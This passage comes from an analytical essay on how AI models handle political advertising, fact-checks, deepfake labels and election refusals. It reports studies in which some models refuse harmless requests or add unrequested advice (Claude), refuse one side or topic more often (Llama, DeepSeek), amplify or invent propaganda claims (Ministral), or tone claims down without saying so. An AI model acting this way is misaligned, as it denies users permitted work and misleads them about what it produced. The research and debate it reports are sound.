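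Section 113 falls between the two because it gives a defence to publishers who had no say in the content and no reason to know it was wrong. This protects a station that runs a party's advertisement without reviewing it. But the defence becomes harder to use once a rival sends the station evidence against the claim, and the station may drop the advertisement without waiting for the Commissioner. A rival could get an accurate advertisement taken off the air this way. The defence also discourages stations from suggesting more careful wording, since a station that does so has arguably taken part in deciding the content.

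A model that writes an advertisement is more like a copywriter than a station, while a model that labels posts does so for the platform that carries them. The company behind either model has much the same incentive as a station deciding whether to run an outside group's advertisement. A false leaflet written by its model could make the news, but the accurate leaflets that the model declined to write will not.

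OpenAI's and Anthropic's bias tests count political refusals against a model, which now creates some pressure against refusing. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) doubts that such refusals are a sign of bias. He has a point if a model refuses everyone equally, but a model that refuses one side more often is plainly biased.

### What the companies prohibit

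OpenAI's rules depend mostly on how a campaign will use the text. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow people to draft speeches and talking points and brainstorm slogans that a person will deliver. They prohibit "scaled campaign messaging", such as campaign emails, texts, posts and advertisements tailored to groups of voters, even if a human reviews each message. A candidate may therefore use ChatGPT to draft a speech attacking a rival's supposed death tax, but her staff may not use it to produce a thousand personalised emails, even if the emails describe the rival's tax policy accurately.

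The rules address truth mainly by banning fakes, including fake endorsements, testimonials and voter letters, and deceptive synthetic media. OpenAI also treats images differently from text. In an October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company announced that ChatGPT would answer requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons instead of realistic images. This is a compromise between refusing and complying, because the user still gets an illustration, but one that people are unlikely to mistake for evidence.

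Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns and fake content meant to influence political debate, but treats writing campaign content as legitimate. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations (coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion), the figures fell to 94% and 90%. Anthropic wrote the rules, the requests and the definition of "appropriate", so these results show how well the models follow the company's policy, but not whether the policy prohibits the right things.

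Other companies have published less. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI. In June 2026, Google's ordinary search page still left out AI-written answers on elections, although Gemini was answering such questions. This blanket refusal inconveniences users little because they still get a page of links.

### How often models refuse

Models very rarely refuse to argue one side of a policy question. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models Swedish-language writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. The tasks included speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions, and covered 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro. The models had to argue in some tasks that a proposal was a good idea and in others that it was a bad one.

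Only 0.9% of the 146,350 usable responses were refusals. DeepSeek's model refused most often, at 2.9%, and Mistral's least, at 0.1%. Requests to argue against a proposal produced text mainly or wholly against it at least 97% of the time for every model. Requests to argue in favour worked somewhat less well, between 83% and 93% of the time. Since there were so few refusals, most of the shortfall was probably text that came out more balanced than the user wanted. (Another model classified the responses, and the researchers had not finished checking its work by hand.)

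Models differ much more in how they respond to requests to spread doubtful factual claims. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. The researchers did not tell the models where the claims came from or whether they were true, and the models could not search the web. As a control, the researchers also asked for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

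| Model | Passed on the state-media claim at full strength or stronger | Made the claim more harmful | Warned that the claim was false or questionable | Wrote the post about an uncontroversial fact as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 28.2% | 96% |
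| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 3.7% | 96% |

The second column matters most for political advertising because it distinguishes repeating a claim from inventing evidence for it. One of Mistral's small Ministral models added an accusation about turning deadly germs into weapons that was not in the claim it had received. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time and never made a claim worse. It toned the claim down in 35% of its responses and did not pass it on in another fifth.

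Claude's caution also interferes with harmless requests. Opus 5 wrote only 70% of the harmless posts as asked. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same score, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's near-perfect score on legitimate requests, although that test used earlier or different models and scored them differently. A campaign volunteer who wants a short post about a party's record would probably find the outside result more informative.

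The state-media claims also include some that section 113 would not cover. Quelle and colleagues excluded claims that a fact-checking model had rated true, but kept ones it could not verify, and they acknowledge that some propaganda consists of predictions, such as that Ukraine cannot win. A model that writes a post predicting this has not necessarily written anything false. The figures are therefore a better measure of how readily models help a propaganda campaign than of how readily they write falsehoods.

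AI systems sometimes refuse to write political claims for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When asked to write posts, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 96% of the uncontroversial ones but only 18% of those making well-supported criticisms of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. This is much like a commissioner dismissing accurate complaints because they embarrass the government.

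### Refusing one side more than the other

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the person asking a political question. Meta's Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the time when the biography suggested a conservative, compared with 7% for people with no evident ideology. Its rate for conservatives was 4.4 times its rate for people at the other end of the spectrum. The older Llama 3.1 8B also refused conservatives more often. A conservative campaigner using either model would have had good grounds for complaint, but both refused far more than most current models do, so the finding is weak evidence about the best chatbots.

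An AI system's response can depend on the subject of a request as well as on who makes it. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and got a long list of charges under ten headings. Asked to do the same for Islam, the model declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of certain laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer might be defensible alone, but a user who saw only one of them would not have noticed the difference in treatment.

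Their overall scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64% on "helpfulness consistency", GPT-5.5 76% and Grok 4.1 Fast 88%. Despite its name, this measure averages how helpful each response was, without comparing the two sides. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about 50%, as would a model that half-helped both. Anthropic's own test does compare paired answers, and Anthropic reported a score of 95% for Opus 4.7's even-handedness, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

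Many tests of bias would miss unequal refusals, because the usual procedure deletes refusals before scoring the remaining text. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a difference this procedure would have removed from the results. If applied to political parties, the same procedure could rate a model as neutral because it wrote polite text about both, even if it refused requests from one party's volunteers twice as often as the other's.

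### Inventing a quotation and arguing a position

A refusal is easiest to defend when a quotation has been altered, as Leanne Castley's was in the ACT. Suppose a Labor volunteer asks a model for an advertisement in which Castley says that "women should definitely not be allowed abortions". If the model has her actual statement, which was about how readily women could get an abortion, it should decline to attribute the altered words to her. It can then offer to write a harsh advertisement that quotes her correctly and argues that her position would hurt women.

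The volunteer still has everything she needs for an honest campaign. Her party can still call Castley extreme, as Labor called Kris Hanna soft on crime, and voters can compare the label with the quotation. If the model refused to write any attack on Castley, it would suppress an opinion that even section 113 allows. The Swedish results suggest that models seldom refuse so broadly.

Disputed claims are harder, because the model often cannot tell whether they are true. A volunteer who asks for a leaflet about a rival's death tax may have a policy document or be repeating a rumour. The model can ask for her source or leave a space for it in the leaflet. It can also tone the claim down, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did, but then it should tell her what it changed and why. Otherwise she may publish a weaker claim than her evidence supports, or restore the stronger one without learning what was wrong with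 it.

Fiction needs an exception. A novelist may invent a politician's speech, and a satirist may attribute absurd statements to a real politician. The model can write these if the text is obviously fiction or satire, though someone can later post an excerpt as real.

### What AI fact-checks do to readers

The best-known early experiment on AI fact-checks had discouraging results. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna and colleagues tested whether checks written by ChatGPT 3.5 helped people tell true political headlines from false ones. According to *Beyond AI advice*, the study had 2,159 American participants and used 40 headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favourable to each party.

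DeVerna and colleagues report that an AI model's fact-checks did not significantly improve people's judgment of headlines or their choices about what to share, whereas fact-checks written by humans improved both. Readers believed true headlines less when the model called them false, and believed dubious headlines more when it was unsure about them. Abstaining therefore seems to change what readers believe, perhaps because they assume that a fact-checker would have caught a false claim.

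That result reflects the performance of ChatGPT 3.5, which confirmed only 15% of the true headlines, more than that of AI fact-checks in general. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a later experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand with 1,592 Americans, in which seeing fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity meaningfully improved the accuracy of people's beliefs.

Readers' politics seems to affect how they respond to fact-checks and warning labels less than one might expect. The earlier research that *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* reviews found that people across the parties generally adjusted their trust and their willingness to share in the right direction, though some platforms' labels worked less well on Republicans. Mistaken warnings could also reduce trust in accurate content, as ChatGPT 3.5's mistakes did. The better results with Grok and Perplexity may therefore be due more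 to better models than to warier readers.

A verdict without an explanation can also have a large effect. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants saw headlines with a ChatGPT label reading "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". The published statistics imply that the label accounted for about a third of the variation in how accurate people thought the headlines were. Differences in how political groups reacted to the labels accounted for less than 1%. A company that attaches such labels to campaign advertisements would influence what voters believe, whether or not the labels are right.

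### AI-written notes on X

Users of X can propose Community Notes, which are short corrections that cite sources. X attaches a note to a post only after people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. X now lets AI systems propose notes too. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built such a system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by humans on the same group of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

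Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human ones on a 100-point scale, and left-leaning raters favoured them by nearly as much. Right-leaning raters favoured them by only about one point. The tags raters chose suggest they found the AI's notes less opinionated and better sourced. The AI's notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a web search may turn up less.

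Even so, X showed 13% of the AI's notes to the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. This was partly because X let the AI write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most human notes came first and collected more ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it was correct. Requiring agreement protects against partisan labels, but it can also keep an accurate note hidden. In 2018, a note explaining that most of the Liberals' $302 energy saving would have come without their plan might never have won over enough Liberal voters, whereas the Commissioner could ask for a retraction without their approval.

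### Labels on how an advertisement was made

By June 2026, 31 American states had laws on election deepfakes, and 28 of them required a disclosure label, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, banned certain deepfakes. In Louisiana, a campaign that fakes a video of a state candidate confessing to bribery can meet the disclosure rule by adding a clear warning, although other laws may still apply. In Maryland, the same warning would not make the video lawful if the campaign's conduct met the law's tests for knowledge, intent and harm.

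Many political advertisers do not disclose their use of AI, which Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame on the patchwork of state laws. Their project's September count was 164 advertisements, about seven in ten of which carried no AI disclosure. Some of these were probably lawful, since the count includes harmless uses of AI and some laws have exemptions, such as Louisiana's for candidates for federal office. Others may have been unlawful. In New York, which requires disclosure, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, ran a video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani chat in a park. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the small print names Blakeman's campaign but does not mention AI. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint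 in August.

Section 315 bars stations from censoring a candidate's advertisement, which may also prevent them from adding an AI warning to it. Petro and Bartlett therefore expect challenges to state laws that require one. The ban on censorship does not cover outside groups' advertisements, and a station may have to insert the warning in those itself. Idaho exempts stations when federal law requires them to run a candidate's advertisement. But Minnesota's law appears to make anyone who circulates a banned deepfake liable, which gives stations another reason to reject outside groups' advertisements.

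Australia is considering its own federal rules. In September 2026, the Australian Electoral Commission's *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026) invited submissions on labelling deepfakes under the rules for identifying who is behind an advertisement.

A label of this kind does not show voters whether the advertisement's claims are true. Labor's 2022 advertisement on ambulance ramping featured an ambulance officer, and if she was a real person speaking on camera, no AI label would apply. If Labor had generated her with AI, the label would have shown that the officer was fake, but not that ramping had fallen since October. A small party that used AI to illustrate an accurate budget figure would still have to label its advertisement.

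People partly treat an AI label on content as a judgment of its accuracy. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), readers thought articles less accurate when a notice said that ChatGPT had written them, though the notice had little effect on outcomes such as support for the policy under discussion. The Kansas Press Association's article summarises two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which warnings on misleading AI-made images reduced belief in the posts' claims. But warnings that merely identified an image as AI-made barely changed willingness to share or otherwise engage with the posts. The article also cites research in which an AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate, and warns that labels can cast doubt on accurate information. Voters may also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an advertisement without a label is genuine, when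 most AI-made advertisements carry none.

### Choosing between an answer, a label and a refusal

When a voter asks whether a claim is true, a model should normally answer with evidence, or withhold judgment and explain what evidence is missing. If it refuses, the voter still has the advertisement but nothing to check it against. A wrong answer also does less damage than a wrong label, because it reaches only the person who asked, and that person can question it.

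One objection is that models can argue people into false beliefs as well as out of them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), an experiment with 789 Americans, Google's Gemini discussed an attempted assassination with people and reduced their belief in conspiracy theories about it. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a model instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory could persuade people too. Users cannot see a chatbot's instructions, so fluency is not enough reason to believe its answer. The model should link to evidence that the user can open. Trying the links would have exposed Gemma's invented story about Marsha Blackburn.

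A label needs stronger grounds than an answer, because it reaches people who did not ask and leaves little room for explanation. Labels suit errors that the platform can state in a sentence and trace to a source. A good label for the $302 advertisement would have been "According to the modelling cited here, most of this saving comes from other causes." Voters would have learned much less from the word "misleading", which would also have invited an argument about bias. Platforms should not label "soft on crime" false, because a label has no space to set out Hanna's speeches.

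This standard leaves many false claims unlabelled. A claim that cites no source is harder to label than one that misreports its source, and by the time the evidence is clear, many people will have voted. A platform could label more claims by accepting weaker evidence, but a mistaken label can make readers doubt a true claim and might lose an honest advertiser some votes. Rivals, journalists and, in South Australia, the Commissioner can still challenge claims that the platform doesn't label.

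Refusal makes the most sense when a user asks a model to fabricate evidence, such as a quotation, a document, an endorsement or a realistic recording of something that never happened. A campaigner can write "my opponent will close your hospital" in a few seconds without AI, so refusing to write it achieves little. A convincing fake memo ordering the closure takes more skill to produce, and gives voters who see it much better reason to believe the claim.

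An AI model should refuse to write a lie for a real political leaflet even if the lie involves no fabricated evidence. In 1997, for example, the Liberals told voters that a vote for an independent would make Mike Rann premier "thanks to preferences", which is not how the voting system works. A model that can recognize this error should explain it and offer an accurate alternative, such as saying that voters who want to keep Rann out should rank the Liberal above Labor. It should still write the rest of the leaflet.

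Volume is a separate problem. Ten thousand messages from supposed local residents could overwhelm a small electorate even if each one stated a fair opinion. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging addresses this better than a test of truth could, but it also stops an honest independent candidate from using ChatGPT to write emails that a large party can pay staff to write. A narrower rule might let candidates send such emails under their own names and refuse only messages from invented residents.
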